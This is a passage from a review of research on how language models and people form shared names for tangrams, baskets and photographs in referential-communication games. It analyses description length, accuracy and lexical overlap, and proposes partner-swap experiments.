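Comparisons also need to account for differences in session length. Wang and colleagues divided each session into ten equal parts, but models had gone through far fewer repetitions than people by the last part. Their comparison of first and second mentions is fairer. The second time they described a piece, people went from 29.0 words to 15.3 (down 47%), while models went from 71.7 to 69.1 (down 4%).

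### Reading the measures together

In the first basket experiment, AI directors with human matchers shortened their referring expressions by 37 content words per round, about as much as human pairs did. But accuracy fell by 15 percentage points per round in the mixed pairs and rose by 4 in the human pairs, so length alone doesn't show how well a pair forms pacts.

The table lists the most useful combinations. Overlap here means relative overlap with the previous round.

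| Accuracy | Length of description | Overlap | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or rising | Falls | High | The pair has a pact, is following an instruction to be brief, or has arrived at a name that both partners would have used anyway |
| High | Short from the start | High | The figures are easy to name, the partners share names from training, or a tag has leaked |
| High | Long and flat | High | The director repeats a full description that any matcher could use |
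| Rising | Long and flat | Rising | The partners learn which descriptions work, but don't use that history to say less |
| High | Falls | Low | The director finds a new short description each time, without a settled name |
| Falling | Falls | High | The names are stable but have become too vague |
| Falling | Long and flat | High | The wording is stable, but one partner loses track of the figures or their order |
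| Falling | Falls | Falling | The director says less without keeping to a name, or describes the wrong figures |

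## What pairs of models do when not told to shorten

In 2024, Hua and Artzi tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVA-1.5, in both roles of the game. The better models could follow a human director whose descriptions got shorter, but no model shortened its own descriptions unless prompted to. Those models are now several generations old, but later studies have mostly found the same long descriptions, though their results differ on whether pairs of models become more accurate.

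### Following a partner's short names

In Hua and Artzi's study, the models playing the matcher received messages recorded from 54 human games of six rounds each, so their choices did not affect how quickly the descriptions got shorter.

In one version, GPT-4 saw each message with the four photographs but no record of earlier rounds. Its accuracy fell from 87.5% in the first round to 83.8% in the last, presumably because the later messages made most sense to someone who had played the earlier rounds. Gemini, LLaVA and Claude also lost between one and two points. With the full record, GPT-4's accuracy rose slightly. Both changes are small, but the record seems to have made up for what the shorter messages left out. IDEFICS did much worse, starting at 47% with the record and falling to chance as the number of pictures in its prompt grew.

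When the photographs appeared only once, with fixed labels, GPT-4 and Claude may have reached 100% just by matching words to labels. Hua and Artzi tested this by replacing every photograph with a black square. The models started at about chance and then improved, so they could learn from the text alone. In another version, the researchers showed the photographs normally for five rounds, then shuffled them in the sixth without changing the right answers. This would not have affected a model that relied only on the labels, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 27.3% and Claude's from 98.6% to 22.2%, so both were using the photographs. IDEFICS fell only from 87.5% to 69.4%, which suggests that it relied more on the text.

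### Directors that don't shorten

To test models as the director, Hua and Artzi used GPT-4 as the matcher. The basic instructions didn't mention efficiency, although their example prompt limits each message to fewer than 20 words. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages as the game went on. Messages from IDEFICS and LLaVA stayed the same length, mostly because these models repeated their first message for each photograph.

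The researchers then tried three more specific sets of instructions:

1. The first gave a general principle, which was to provide enough information to identify the target and no more. It also told the model to think about how the amount needed might change during the game, and without this addition the models improved little. GPT-4 and Claude shortened their messages, GPT-4 much less than people do, but both kept changing their words.
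2. The second ordered the model to make its messages shorter and shorter. Gemini now shortened too, and Claude's messages became as short as people's. IDEFICS and LLaVA ignored the order.
3. The third added an order to reuse words from earlier messages and to keep the final version. Only then did GPT-4, Gemini and Claude produce messages that were both shorter and stable.

The descriptions of one photograph show why the third set of instructions was necessary. A human director began with "dirty truck going towards the bridge" and used "dirty truck" in each of the last three rounds. Under the second set of instructions, GPT-4 began with "construction bridge with a concrete mixer truck underneath", and its last three messages were "bridge construction", "overpass work" and "concrete mixer". These are as short as the human's phrase, but the last shares no words with the one before it and describes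 a different part of the photograph, so the matcher has to work out each message afresh.

IDEFICS and LLaVA, by contrast, favoured repetition. To see how strongly, Hua and Artzi made a second version of each human transcript, in which the director used the first-round messages in every round. Both models assigned the repetitive version a higher probability than the original in all 54 games. The researchers couldn't run this test on the other three models because the companies' interfaces didn't allow it.

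### Pairs that can talk freely

A matcher who can only choose a picture can't ask questions or suggest a better name. Imai and colleagues therefore used PhotoBook, a game with no director, in which two players each see three photographs and chat to find out which they have in common. They ran 150 games in which two copies of the same model played together, 50 each for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They stopped after three of the usual five rounds because people's wording clearly converges by the second. The maximum score was 18, and a pair that guessed at random would get about 9.

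| Pair | Score | Words per game | Turns per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 |

People averaged about five words per turn, and GPT-4.1 averaged about 55. People offered a detail or two and waited for a reply, while the models described whole photographs at once.

All three models used fewer words in the third round than in the first, though GPT-4o-mini and Claude used more in the second. They shortened less than people did, and their instructions were to find the shared photographs "as quickly as possible". Scores rose over the rounds for people and GPT-4o-mini and fell for GPT-4.1 and Claude.

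The study used four measures. The first covered game score and the number of words and turns. The second used CLIP, an image-text encoder, to score how well descriptions matched the photographs. People's descriptions matched less closely as they dropped details, yet people scored best in the game, so a close match is a poor sign of understanding. The third was the word novelty rate, which fell in every kind of pair but most steeply in people. The fourth compared whole dialogues with human ones, and GPT-4o-mini's were the most similar.

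Imai and colleagues also found that the models' scores came partly from copying. Players sometimes revealed their guesses during the chat, and their partners then gave the same answers. This helps only when both players have the same correct answers, as they did in 56 of the 150 rounds the researchers checked. GPT-4.1 scored 1.1 points higher out of 6 in those rounds than in the others, while people scored less than 0.1 higher. A revised prompt that warned against sharing guesses reduced GPT-4.1's difference to 0.26. The classic game largely avoids this problem because the director already knows the answer.

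Models did much worse at the twelve-tangram game in *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game*. Over six rounds, pairs of models stayed between 10% and 30% accuracy, while human pairs reached 96%. According to *TRACE*, the five models were GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They had the full conversation and regular reports of their accuracy. The directors' first descriptions seemed largely accurate, so the matchers were probably the weak point. A pair that gets most figures wrong has few successful descriptions to build on, so this result is weak evidence of what the same models would do with figures they could recognise.

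Newer models vary widely as matchers on the same tangrams. In *When Seeing Is Not Enough*, Wang and Rambow (2026) gave eight models first-round descriptions from human games. GPT-5.5 was about 40 points less accurate than people even at its best, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 6 points behind, a gap that could be due to chance. The comparison was demanding because the descriptions came from games in which people got at least 90% right. The result of a tangram game could therefore depend heavily on which model is the matcher, though the study didn't test whether directors shorten their descriptions.

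### Baskets and tangrams

Two studies from 2026 compared pairs of people with pairs of models in the same game and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* reports that GPT-5.2 pairs describing baskets showed no sign of building common ground, while Jones and colleagues report that GPT-5 pairs describing tangrams formed conventions.

| Measure | Baskets, people | Baskets, GPT-5.2 | Tangrams, people | Tangrams, GPT-5 |
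|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first round | 80% | 92% | 81% | 56% |
| Accuracy, last round | over 90% | 77% | 93% | 99% |
| Length, first round | about 450 words in all | 1,355 words in all | 20 words per message | 58 words per message |
| Length, last round | falls by about 75 words a round | 1,384 words in all | 6 words per message | 56 words per message |

The basket study had 32 pairs of people and 18 pairs of models. The models used about 113 words per basket in the first round, counting both partners, and slightly more in the last. The director's descriptions stayed at about 37 content words per basket, and about 60% of those words came from the previous round's description. This overlap mostly shows that the director was writing similar long descriptions each time, though in a pair of people it might be evidence of a pact.

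The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because these models had reasoning turned off and couldn't see the pictures from earlier rounds. When Zeng and colleagues later kept those pictures visible, among other changes, pairs of GPT-5.2 stayed accurate over five rounds of baskets. They still averaged 1,251 words per round when not told to shorten, and pairs of GPT-5.5 averaged 710, with only modest reductions during the game. So the fall in accuracy seems to depend on the setup, while descriptions stayed long even with a different setup and a newer model. GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's latest model at the time of that study, and later models may behave differently.

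Jones and colleagues ran their games in October 2025. The models got the same instructions as the people, plus a note about how to format their answers. The models' accuracy rose from 56% in the first round to 86% in the second and 99% by the fourth. The pairs of models ended up more accurate than the pairs of people but used nine times as many words per message.

Nearly half of the first descriptions failed, whereas most should have worked if the two copies of GPT-5 saw the tangrams in the same way. Something in the record must therefore have made the later ones work. The feedback revealed each target, so by the second round the matcher had a description for every figure, and the director only had to write something similar again.

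The overlap between rounds suggests that this is what happened. By the last round, the models' Jaccard similarity was about twice the human figure of 0.43, or roughly 0.86. For two descriptions with the same number of distinct words, that means about 92% of the words are the same. The partners must also have been using each other's wording. Only about half of the comparisons were between descriptions by the same partner, so even if each model had repeated its own descriptions perfectly, the similarity between partners would have to average about 0.72 to produce an overall figure of 0.86.

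This is good evidence that the pairs used their history, but weaker evidence that they agreed on how to see the figures. Of the models' descriptions, 38% were geometric and 57% mixed geometry with analogy, so the models rarely relied on analogy alone. A matcher can also recognise a repeated description without seeing the figure. If each tangram kept the same label throughout, the matcher could have found the answer in the text, as the models did with Hua and Artzi's black squares.

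Directors also reused more of a description after it succeeded than after it failed, though this comparison doesn't control for some figures being easier to describe.

### Errors in the basket games

One problem in the transcripts from the first basket experiment is that, in later rounds, directors occasionally described the baskets out of order, though their instructions told them to go from the first to the twelfth. This put correctly identified baskets in the wrong positions, so it probably makes the models' understanding look worse than it was.

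The models also confirmed far more than they needed to. In one game, the director described a picnic basket with its lid open to the right and a tall central handle. The matcher repeated the description, said it was placing the basket, and asked whether this was the one with the open lid and not the flat rectangular one. The director said yes and described the basket a third time. The pair had almost the same exchange in the second and fourth rounds. Human matchers usually just typed "done" or "got it".

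Some of this came from the prompt, which told the director to encourage confirmation. The researchers also tried a simpler prompt without the detailed advice on communication. With that prompt, the pair used about a fifth fewer words in the first round, but the total didn't fall over the game, and accuracy went from 100% to 75%. But the line about confirmation was in a different part of the original prompt, so the simpler prompt may still have included it.

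The confirmations didn't always help. Sometimes the matcher asked a sensible question, got a sensible answer, and still chose the wrong basket. At other times, the matcher chose the wrong basket when the director reused a description that had worked in an earlier round. This is hard to reconcile with a pact, which should make a successful description more reliable the next time.

Directors also added new details to descriptions that had already worked. By the fourth round, the picnic basket was described as "more like a little suitcase than a tote". Such changes tend to slow human listeners, but the AI matcher placed the basket correctly, perhaps because the description was detailed enough to identify it without relying on earlier rounds.

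The researchers didn't count these errors, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the fall from 92% to 77%.

### More reasoning and different partners

The same researchers ran small follow-ups with GPT-5.2 at higher reasoning settings, and with GPT-5.2 paired with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each combination at most twice. Each reasoning setting seems to have been run for one session, since every word total is a whole number and every accuracy is a multiple of one twelfth. The table gives the percentage of baskets placed correctly in each round.

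| Director and matcher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with itself, no reasoning (18 pairs) | 92 | 90 | 84 | 77 |
| GPT-5.2 with itself, low reasoning | 100 | 92 | 100 | 92 |
| GPT-5.2 with itself, medium reasoning | 92 | 92 | 100 | 92 |
| GPT-5.2 with itself, high reasoning | 92 | 92 | 83 | 100 |
| GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro | 92 | 71 | 75 | 50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with GPT-5.2 | 83 | 83 | 75 | 50 |
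| GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5 | 25 | 42 | 50 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.2 | 33 | 50 | 50 | 63 |

*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* treats the reasoning results as more evidence against common ground, because accuracy didn't rise steadily. But the pairs with reasoning got 11 or 12 baskets right in the first round, so they had almost no room to improve. It seems more important that none of them declined the way the main group did. They ended with 11, 11 and 12 correct, compared with an average of about 9 for pairs without reasoning. Three sessions are too few to be sure, but they suggest that the decline may be specific to models with reasoning turned off.

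In the session with high reasoning, the referring expressions fell from 663 content words in the first round to 327 in the fourth, while the whole conversation shrank only from 1,981 words to 1,809. The paper doesn't discuss this odd result. The director may have started to shorten its descriptions while the partners kept up their other talk, or the program that extracted the descriptions may have included more repetition in the first round. This condition is worth running again with more pairs.

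The mixed pairs did worse than two copies of GPT-5.2, as one would expect if copies succeed partly because they see and describe things in the same way. But the study had no pairs of two Geminis or two Claudes, so we can't separate the effect of mixing models from the effect of using a model that is worse at this task. The reasoning settings also differed, with Gemini on minimal and Claude on low.

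The pairs with Claude were already down to 25% and 33% in the first round, before they had any history to use, so their main problem can't have been a failure to form pacts. They may have had trouble recognising the baskets or keeping track of the positions. Using more words didn't help them either. With Claude as director, the pair used about 2,690 words in the first round, twice as many as two copies of GPT-5.2.

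### Why the descriptions stay long

The usual explanation is that models have less reason than people to be brief because writing more takes them no effort (Hua and Artzi; Imai and colleagues; Jones and colleagues). The best support comes from Vaduguru and colleagues, whose models formed short, stable names only after training rewarded both success and short messages. This shows that a penalty on length can produce such names, but it doesn't quite show that other models write so much because they lack one.

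Saving effort doesn't fully explain why people shorten their descriptions, since speakers who got no sign of being understood didn't shorten theirs. Pairs of models, by contrast, get regular evidence that they are understood but have little to gain from using fewer words.

Training may also favour long descriptions. Imai and colleagues note that models learn from millions of captions for single images but from very few long conversations about the same images. Later training rewards answers that people find helpful and agreeable, usually one answer at a time. A thorough description is a good answer the first time a question is asked, even if it's a poor one the fifth time. However, Jones and colleagues point out that people may prefer concise replies, in which case their ratings would favour shorter descriptions.

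There is also some evidence that this later training isn't the only cause. Vaduguru and colleagues mainly used a version of Gemma-3-12B without instruction tuning, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it didn't develop short names by itself. But the model is fairly small, and it couldn't write distinct descriptions of different tangrams until the researchers retrained the part that processes images.

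Finally, a model may not need short names because its prompt contains every earlier description, and it can copy even long ones exactly. People would struggle to remember ten descriptions of 58 words each, so short names help their memory as well as saving effort. Jones and colleagues suggest the ability to copy as a reason for their models' stable wording, and it fits the very high overlap between rounds. It fits the basket directors less well, since they kept adding new details even though they had the earlier dialogue. The missing pictures may account for some of those additions.

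None of these studies tested the recall explanation by limiting the record. Experimenters could do this, for example, by letting each model keep only short notes between rounds, with too little space for full descriptions. If exact recall is what makes short names unnecessary, pairs with this limit should start to use them without being told to be brief.

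## Testing whether models' shared wording depends on shared history

When two copies of GPT-5 describe a tangram in the same words, they may be building on what they have said to each other, or each may be describing it much as it would for anyone. Jones and colleagues favour the first explanation because their pairs failed so often at the start. Those early failures are a fair reason to think the matcher learned from the record of earlier exchanges, but that record may not have had to come from its own partner. A matcher that had read another pair's game might have improved just as much.

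Testing whether shared wording depends on shared history requires a comparison that removes the shared history but keeps the figures, model and instructions the same. Psychologists did this by introducing a new partner halfway through. Wang and colleagues instead used finished transcripts, combining contributions from players who had never spoken to each other.

### Building a pseudo-pair

The human transcripts come from the KTH Tangrams corpus, which has 42 pairs and 3,288 single references. The model transcripts come from 45 pairs of GPT-5 instances and have 905 single references. The model pairs all worked through the same series of 80 boards, copied from one human session, but started at staggered points in it.

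A program then looked for pairs to join:

1. It takes a single reference from pair A and searches pair B for references to the same target. For models this means exactly the same piece. For people it means only the same outline, so the colour or size may differ.
2. It keeps the candidates that come from nearly the same position in the session, at most one or two references away.
3. It prefers candidates with a similar number of turns and the same outcome. If there are none, it drops the limit on total turns, and then the requirement about the outcome.
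4. From the candidates that remain, it picks the one with the lowest mismatch score and doesn't use it again.
5. It repeats this for the rest of pair A's references. If there are enough matches, A and B can form a pseudo-pair, and each real pair goes into no more than one.

The mismatch score adds up the differences between the two references:

*s* = *a*|Δ*r*| + *b*|Δ*t*| + |Δ*d*| + |Δ*m*|

Here Δ*r* is the difference in position, Δ*t* the difference in total turns, and Δ*d* and Δ*m* the differences in the director's turns and the matcher's turns. Under the strictest settings, *a* is 1.5 and *b* is 1. If one reference comes a position later and its matcher took one extra turn, the score is 1.5 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3.5. (The full formula has another term for the outcome, but it can't change which candidate wins at this step.)

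In the last step, when several pairs could partner pair A, the program adds up each candidate's scores and picks the one with the highest total. This favours partners with many matches, but it can also favour partners with worse matches. The matches were still close. Positions were identical in 82% of the model matches and 42% of the human ones, and only one match in each group was two positions apart.

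The procedure produced 20 model pseudo-pairs with 238 single references, and 21 human pseudo-pairs with 204. The human number is small for such a large corpus, partly because the program had to leave out 1,016 references in which the matcher clicked without saying anything.

### Lexical cores

A program next counts shared wording without treating every small variation as a new name. It finds the words and phrases that both partners used, then discards function words, very common words, and phrases that are mostly filler. It reduces the remaining content words to dictionary form and puts two phrases in the same group, called a lexical core, if their content words have a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.6.

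"Green crown" is grouped with "green pointed crown" because they share two of three distinct words (0.67), but not with "green hat", with which it shares one of three (0.33). Wang and colleagues give "the angular piece" and "angular shape" as an example of phrases with the same core, but these score 0.33, so they would merge only if an earlier filter had removed "piece" and "shape".

The main measure is the share of turns that contain at least one of the pair's cores. The list of cores covers the whole session, so a turn can count even if the partner used the word for a different piece. The measure is therefore a loose stand-in for a pact, which links a name to a particular figure.

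### Real pairs against pseudo-pairs

| | People, real | People, pseudo | GPT-5, real | GPT-5, pseudo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 42 | 21 | 45 | 20 |
| Single references per pair | 78.3 | 9.7 | 20.1 | 11.9 |
| Lexical cores per pair | 12.0 | 0.5 | 68.5 | 26.4 |
| Share of turns with a core | about 0.2 | near zero | 0.979 | 0.982 |

The odds of a turn containing a shared core were 6.85 times as high in human pairs who had really talked as in human pseudo-pairs. The 21 pseudo-pairs had only 14 shared expressions in total, and 13 had none.

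Nearly all of the models' turns contained a core, whether or not the partners had met. The odds ratio was 1.26, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.61. The interval includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the comparison doesn't clearly show that shared history mattered.

Human pairs also shortened their descriptions more than the models did. They used half as many content words by the middle of the session as at the start, and about 30% as many near the end, while the models stayed at about 90%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models coordinated without conceptual pacts.

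The result clearly supports the narrower claim that two copies of GPT-5 will share a great deal of vocabulary even with no shared history. Anyone who reports high overlap between models as evidence of agreement now has to show that it exceeds this baseline. It is less clear whether GPT-5 formed no pacts.

### A measure with no room to rise

If 98% of turns contain a shared core without any shared history, history can add at most two percentage points. Only about nine of the 508 turns in the model pseudo-pairs lacked a core, and the comparison depends on those nine. The averages in the table point slightly the opposite way from the published odds ratio. The ratio computed directly from those averages, 0.979 and 0.982, would be about 0.85, but the published figure comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between pairs.

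The published intervals also look too narrow for such small counts. Even if every turn were independent, nine turns would give an interval of roughly 0.6 to 2.6 for the models. The same rough calculation for people gives about 5 to 10, while the paper reports 6.51 to 7.20. The human difference is large under either interval, but the model result is compatible with both no effect of history and a fairly big one.

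Real model pairs and pseudo-pairs may differ on another measure, with about 3.4 cores per single reference in real pairs and 2.2 in pseudo-pairs. This could be because the real sessions were longer, which gave each partner more chances to use a word that the other had used. If so, length must also explain part of the human result, since the real human sessions were eight times as long as the pseudo-pairs. Matching people only on a piece's outline has a similar effect, because the two speakers may have been describing pieces of different colours. Both choices make people and models look more different than they are.

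Session length and piece colours can't explain everything about the human pairs. Over the first 30 references, the share of turns with a core rose from about 10% to more than 30% in real human pairs, but mostly stayed near zero in the pseudo-pairs. Neither factor changes as the game goes on, so neither would produce a rise. A fairer comparison would cut each real pair's session to the length of its pseudo-pair's before looking for cores, and would match people on the exact piece where possible.

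Wang and colleagues also tracked how much shared wording a pair produced over time, dividing the number of cores in each reference by the highest number the pair ever reached. For real model pairs, this ratio peaked at around the seventh to tenth reference and then declined. The curve for pseudo-pairs was similar but lower, with a modest gap in the middle. Wang and colleagues describe this as a marginal sign of partner-specific grounding, which is a weaker conclusion than "no pacts". The curves are hard to read beyond about the first ten references, because many pseudo-pairs had no references left by then.

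The length of the games is a bigger problem. Leaked tags ended every model session early, so most pieces came up only once or twice, which gave a pair little opportunity to settle on a name. Short sessions don't fully explain the difference in description length, though, because people had already shortened their descriptions by nearly half at the second mention and the models hadn't.

The leaks probably also explain why models tended to fail late in the game. The odds of success fell to about a third with each standard deviation later in position, and the paper suggests that this is because later references draw most on shared history. However, 45 of the 905 references failed, and 45 sessions ended in a leak. If these are the same events, as seems likely because the counts match, the failures came last because a leak stopped the game.

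Finally, the two speakers in a pseudo-pair have no shared history, but they also aren't responding to each other, so the comparison also removes any echo of what a partner has just said. Some of the large difference for people may therefore come from matchers who repeat a phrase to confirm it. The study also tested only one model, at one setting, on boards from one human session.

### The same kind of control away from the ceiling

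This type of comparison can detect an effect of history in a language model. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, applied it to grammar. They gave 17 copies of GPT-4o different "language personas", so that the copies started out writing differently, and had every copy talk to every other about what makes a good day. They removed 12 conversations that had got stuck in a loop, which left 124.

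They cut each conversation in half and listed the grammatical rules behind the sentences. For a rule in one speaker's second half, they checked whether it appeared in the other speaker's first half, and whether it appeared in the first half of an unrelated conversation. The odds of finding the rule were about 22% higher in the same conversation (coefficient 0.198). In 650 recorded telephone conversations between people, the odds were about 26% higher (coefficient 0.228).

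Three choices kept scores on this measure from bunching near the maximum and made it fairer. The researchers used speakers who started with different habits, and they dropped the most common rules, which nearly every speaker uses. They also adjusted for how many different rules the earlier speaker had used, since a longer list is more likely to contain any given rule. All three choices could also be applied to the pseudo-pair comparison, for instance by ignoring words that most directors use for a piece.

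Kandra and colleagues avoid calling the models' growing similarity "alignment", because the word suggests a human mental process and the similarity may have a different cause. Their result shows that a partner's writing changes what GPT-4o writes, but not that GPT-4o treats the partner as someone who knows certain things.

### Reading another pair's history

Researchers can also change the history and see whether a matcher still understands. Tan and colleagues did this with descriptions from ten human games and four open models, one each from the Gemma, Kimi, Llama and Qwen families. Before each description, the model received one of the following:

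- the earlier references from the same game, in the original order, shuffled or reversed;
- the same references in the original order, but without those to the current target;
- references from one other game, or from a mixture of games;
- nothing.

The models reached about 80% accuracy with the history of the same game but only 30% to 50% with the history of another game, although it covered the same twelve tangrams. Accuracy was also low when the researchers removed only the references to the current target. So the models weren't just getting used to the task, and they couldn't work out a pair's name for one tangram from its names for the others. The low accuracy with another game's history also confirms that the human names were specific to particular games.

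Matching words to the fixed letters may explain some of this. When the researchers reran everything without the picture, most models did worse, so they had been using it. Llama 3.2, however, did better in most conditions.

None of these models had played the game, but the prompt presented each one as a matcher who had been there from the start and had never made a mistake. It was laid out as a chat in which people's descriptions came from the user and the right letters came from the model. The models used this history well. Overhearing a conversation and taking part in it are different experiences for a person, but a model receives both as text in the prompt. High accuracy with the right record therefore can't show whether a model is using the history as a participant or as an overhearer.

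*LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the pseudo-pairs study, tested overhearing more directly. It used unpublished recordings from 2001, so the dialogues could not have been in the models' training data. Ten pairs of students had matched ten pictures of baskets and ten of dogs, over four rounds each, without error. Seven models read the transcripts and tried to put the pictures in the director's order. There were three spare pictures, and the arrangement changed every round.

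To see whether history helped, the researchers started the models in different rounds. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet got between 46% and 77% right, depending on the round and the starting point. The best open model reached 43%. In Schober and Clark's study, human overhearers who listened from the beginning went from about 80% to 90% over four rounds, while those who joined in the third round got only 68% to 73%. Among the models, only GPT-4o and Claude tended to do better the earlier they started, by about four points per round with the baskets.

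The models don't improve consistently, as the paper concludes, but the three strongest did improve a little when they started in the first round. Their gains were 1.6 to 3.5 points per round and reliable in five cases out of six. The descriptions also got much shorter over the same rounds, which makes them harder to understand without the history, so even a model whose score stayed the same might have been making some use of it.

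Further tests with GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 VL 32B suggest that much of the difficulty was keeping track of a long, messy conversation. Telling the models the right answers after each round made no reliable difference, and giving them all four transcripts at once lowered GPT-4o's accuracy with the baskets by 15 to 26 points after the first round. But when the researchers split the first-round transcripts into single descriptions, accuracy rose by 13 to 17 points in three of the four combinations of model and picture set.

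This may also be why the two studies disagree about how well models use a history. The matchers that Tan and colleagues tested made one choice at a time, and the letters never changed. The overhearers had to place ten pictures from one transcript, and an old answer such as "number 7" referred to an earlier arrangement. Both sets of models are well behind current ones, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence of what a newer model could do.

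Neither study tests whether models share a history, because people wrote all the descriptions and the models could not influence them. A model might be a poor overhearer and still agree on names in its own games, as people do. It might also read records very well without ever considering who else has read them. Whether a model considers this should show in how it writes for different partners when it is the director.

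### Swapping the partner

In the human experiments, directors who got a new matcher after six rounds went back to longer descriptions, as Hawkins and colleagues note, and then shortened them again. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published the same test on language models. The test would be fairly cheap to run but would need some changes.

Unlike a person, a model director can't see that its partner has been replaced, so the experimenter has to tell it in the prompt. Otherwise, it has no reason to write differently until the new matcher makes a mistake or asks a question. The director also has to keep its full record, because without the old names it will start again with long descriptions whatever it believes about its partner. Preferably, the prompt should also indicate what the new matcher has seen.

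One model acts as director for six rounds with the same matcher. The experimenter then saves both prompts and runs the seventh round several times from that point, with a different partner each time. Every pair serves as its own control, because these runs all share the same first six rounds. Human participants can't repeat the seventh round this way, since a director can meet her second partner only once.

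| Partner in the seventh round | What the director learns | If names are partner-specific | If the director just reuses its record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original matcher, after a pause | The partner is the same | Short names, few errors | Short names, few errors |
| A newcomer with no record | The partner has seen nothing | Longer descriptions from the first figure | Short names, more errors |
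| A newcomer with the full record | The partner has read the whole game | Short names, or slightly longer ones | Short names, few errors |
| A newcomer with another pair's record | The partner knows the figures from another game | Longer descriptions | Short names, more errors |
| A newcomer with no record | Nothing | Short names until something goes wrong | Short names until something goes wrong |

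A director that writes complete descriptions for any reader would produce long messages in every row, and the newcomers would do about as well as the original matcher. The pseudo-pair results suggest that GPT-5 writes this way under ordinary instructions.

The second and third rows matter most. If a director lengthens its descriptions for both newcomers, it may just be reacting to the word "new", but if it does so only for the newcomer without a record, it is taking account of what the partner knows. The timing also matters, because a director that adds detail only after an error could be following a simple rule about failure. The original matcher should also come back for an eighth round, to see whether the director uses the short names again.

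A simple index would make the results easier to compare. If *L*₁, *L*₆ and *L*₇ are the average description lengths in those rounds, the return to long descriptions is

(*L*₇ − *L*₆) / (*L*₁ − *L*₆).

The score is 0 if the director continues as before and 1 if it starts over. In a 1992 study, people given a naive partner scored about two thirds.

The index is uninformative if descriptions never got shorter, so the test needs a director that uses short names. Zeng and colleagues got GPT-5.5 to use labels such as "bunny red eye" by instructing it to be brief. They warn that short expressions may not help a partner who sees the object differently, and a swap would reveal whether they do. But their prompt also forbids longer descriptions unless the partner keeps getting it wrong, so a director that gave a newcomer two words would only be following instructions. The experimenter should therefore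 remove the brevity instructions before the seventh round in every condition. The original matcher's row then shows whether the director keeps using the short names without them.

The speaker that Vaduguru and colleagues trained to be both brief and successful does not need such an order. But they started from a model without instruction tuning, so the speaker may ignore a sentence about a new partner.

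Choosing the newcomer is also difficult. A copy of the original matcher might understand "bunny red eye" without any history, because it sees the basket in the same way. A different model is a stricter test, but it has to be good at the task. When GPT-5.2 directed Claude Opus 4.5 in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, the pair placed only a quarter of the baskets correctly in the first round, so a failure after a swap would have been very weak evidence that the wording depended on shared history. Each newcomer should first show that it can follow the director's original long descriptions.

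Testing the matcher's side takes even fewer resources. The experimenter gives the director's sixth-round messages to copies of the matcher that have the pair's own record, another pair's record, or no record. Tan and colleagues used this design, but here the names are ones that models came up with. If accuracy is the same in all three conditions, the names don't depend on the pair's history, however consistently the pair used them.

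The closest existing work varies the listener's knowledge from before the game. In *Speaking the Language of Your Listener* (2023), a speaker model adapted its descriptions to listeners familiar with different kinds of pictures, and the listeners found the right picture more often. For example, the speaker mentioned bookshelves when describing a photograph of a salad to a listener familiar with indoor scenes. A partner swap would instead vary the listener's history with the speaker.

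## Pairing people with models

Two copies of a model may succeed at the game partly because they see and describe figures in the same way. A person and a model won't necessarily do so. If the person describes a figure as an ice skater and the model describes it as a diamond above a triangle, one has to adopt the other's description, or they must find a new one together. Success in a mixed pair is therefore better evidence that the partners reached an agreement during the game.

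Partners who start with different habits can still agree on what to call things. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026), a review of how people adapt to different partners, describes a 1997 study by Bortfeld and Brennan in which native speakers matched picture cards with non-native speakers. These pairs used nearly twice as many words as pairs of native speakers but converged on shared expressions to about the same extent.

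### Tangrams with GPT-5

Jones and colleagues paired students with either another student or GPT-5. The instructions referred to the other player only as a "partner", and students paired with the model waited for a random time, as if the program were looking for another player.

In the first experiment, mixed pairs got 54% of the tangrams right in the first round, about the same as pairs of models. But the pairs of models reached 86% in the second round, while the mixed pairs reached only about 70% by the fifth. In that round, the mixed pairs' messages still averaged about 30 words, compared with 6 in pairs of people. People often proposed a short analogy that the model did not adopt, and they wrote longer messages to the model than to other people.

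Overlap between successive descriptions of a figure, measured by Jaccard similarity, rose from about 0.23 to 0.30 in mixed pairs and to 0.43 in pairs of people. Some of this gap arises because Jaccard similarity penalizes differences in length. If a person uses 10 words and the model later uses 50, the score can't exceed 0.2.

The same problem affects another finding. Directors usually reused more of a description if it had worked the last time, but GPT-5 didn't reliably do this when its matcher was a person. Jones and colleagues suggest this insensitivity could explain why mixed pairs did so badly. However, the partners took turns as director, so the earlier description was often the person's short one, and the model's next description would have scored low for reuse whether or not the earlier one had worked.

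In the second experiment, some people played with a GPT-5 given extra instructions to use analogies and keep its messages short. Mixed pairs now wrote messages as short as those of human pairs. The model also reused more of a description after a success, which suggests that its earlier insensitivity to success was partly caused by writing so much. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the ordinary prompt (*p* = 0.04). Overlap also rose, but that could have been chance. Pairs of people still scored clearly higher on both measures.

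Two copies of GPT-5 did very well with the same instructions, so Jones and colleagues conclude that the remaining problem comes from pairing a person with a model. This comparison slightly favours the model pairs, because the researchers had refined the prompt by watching games between two models. Instructions refined in games with people might have narrowed the gap. The paper reports accuracy only for each mixed pair as a whole, so it doesn't show whether people misunderstood the model or the model misunderstood people.

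### Baskets with GPT-5.2

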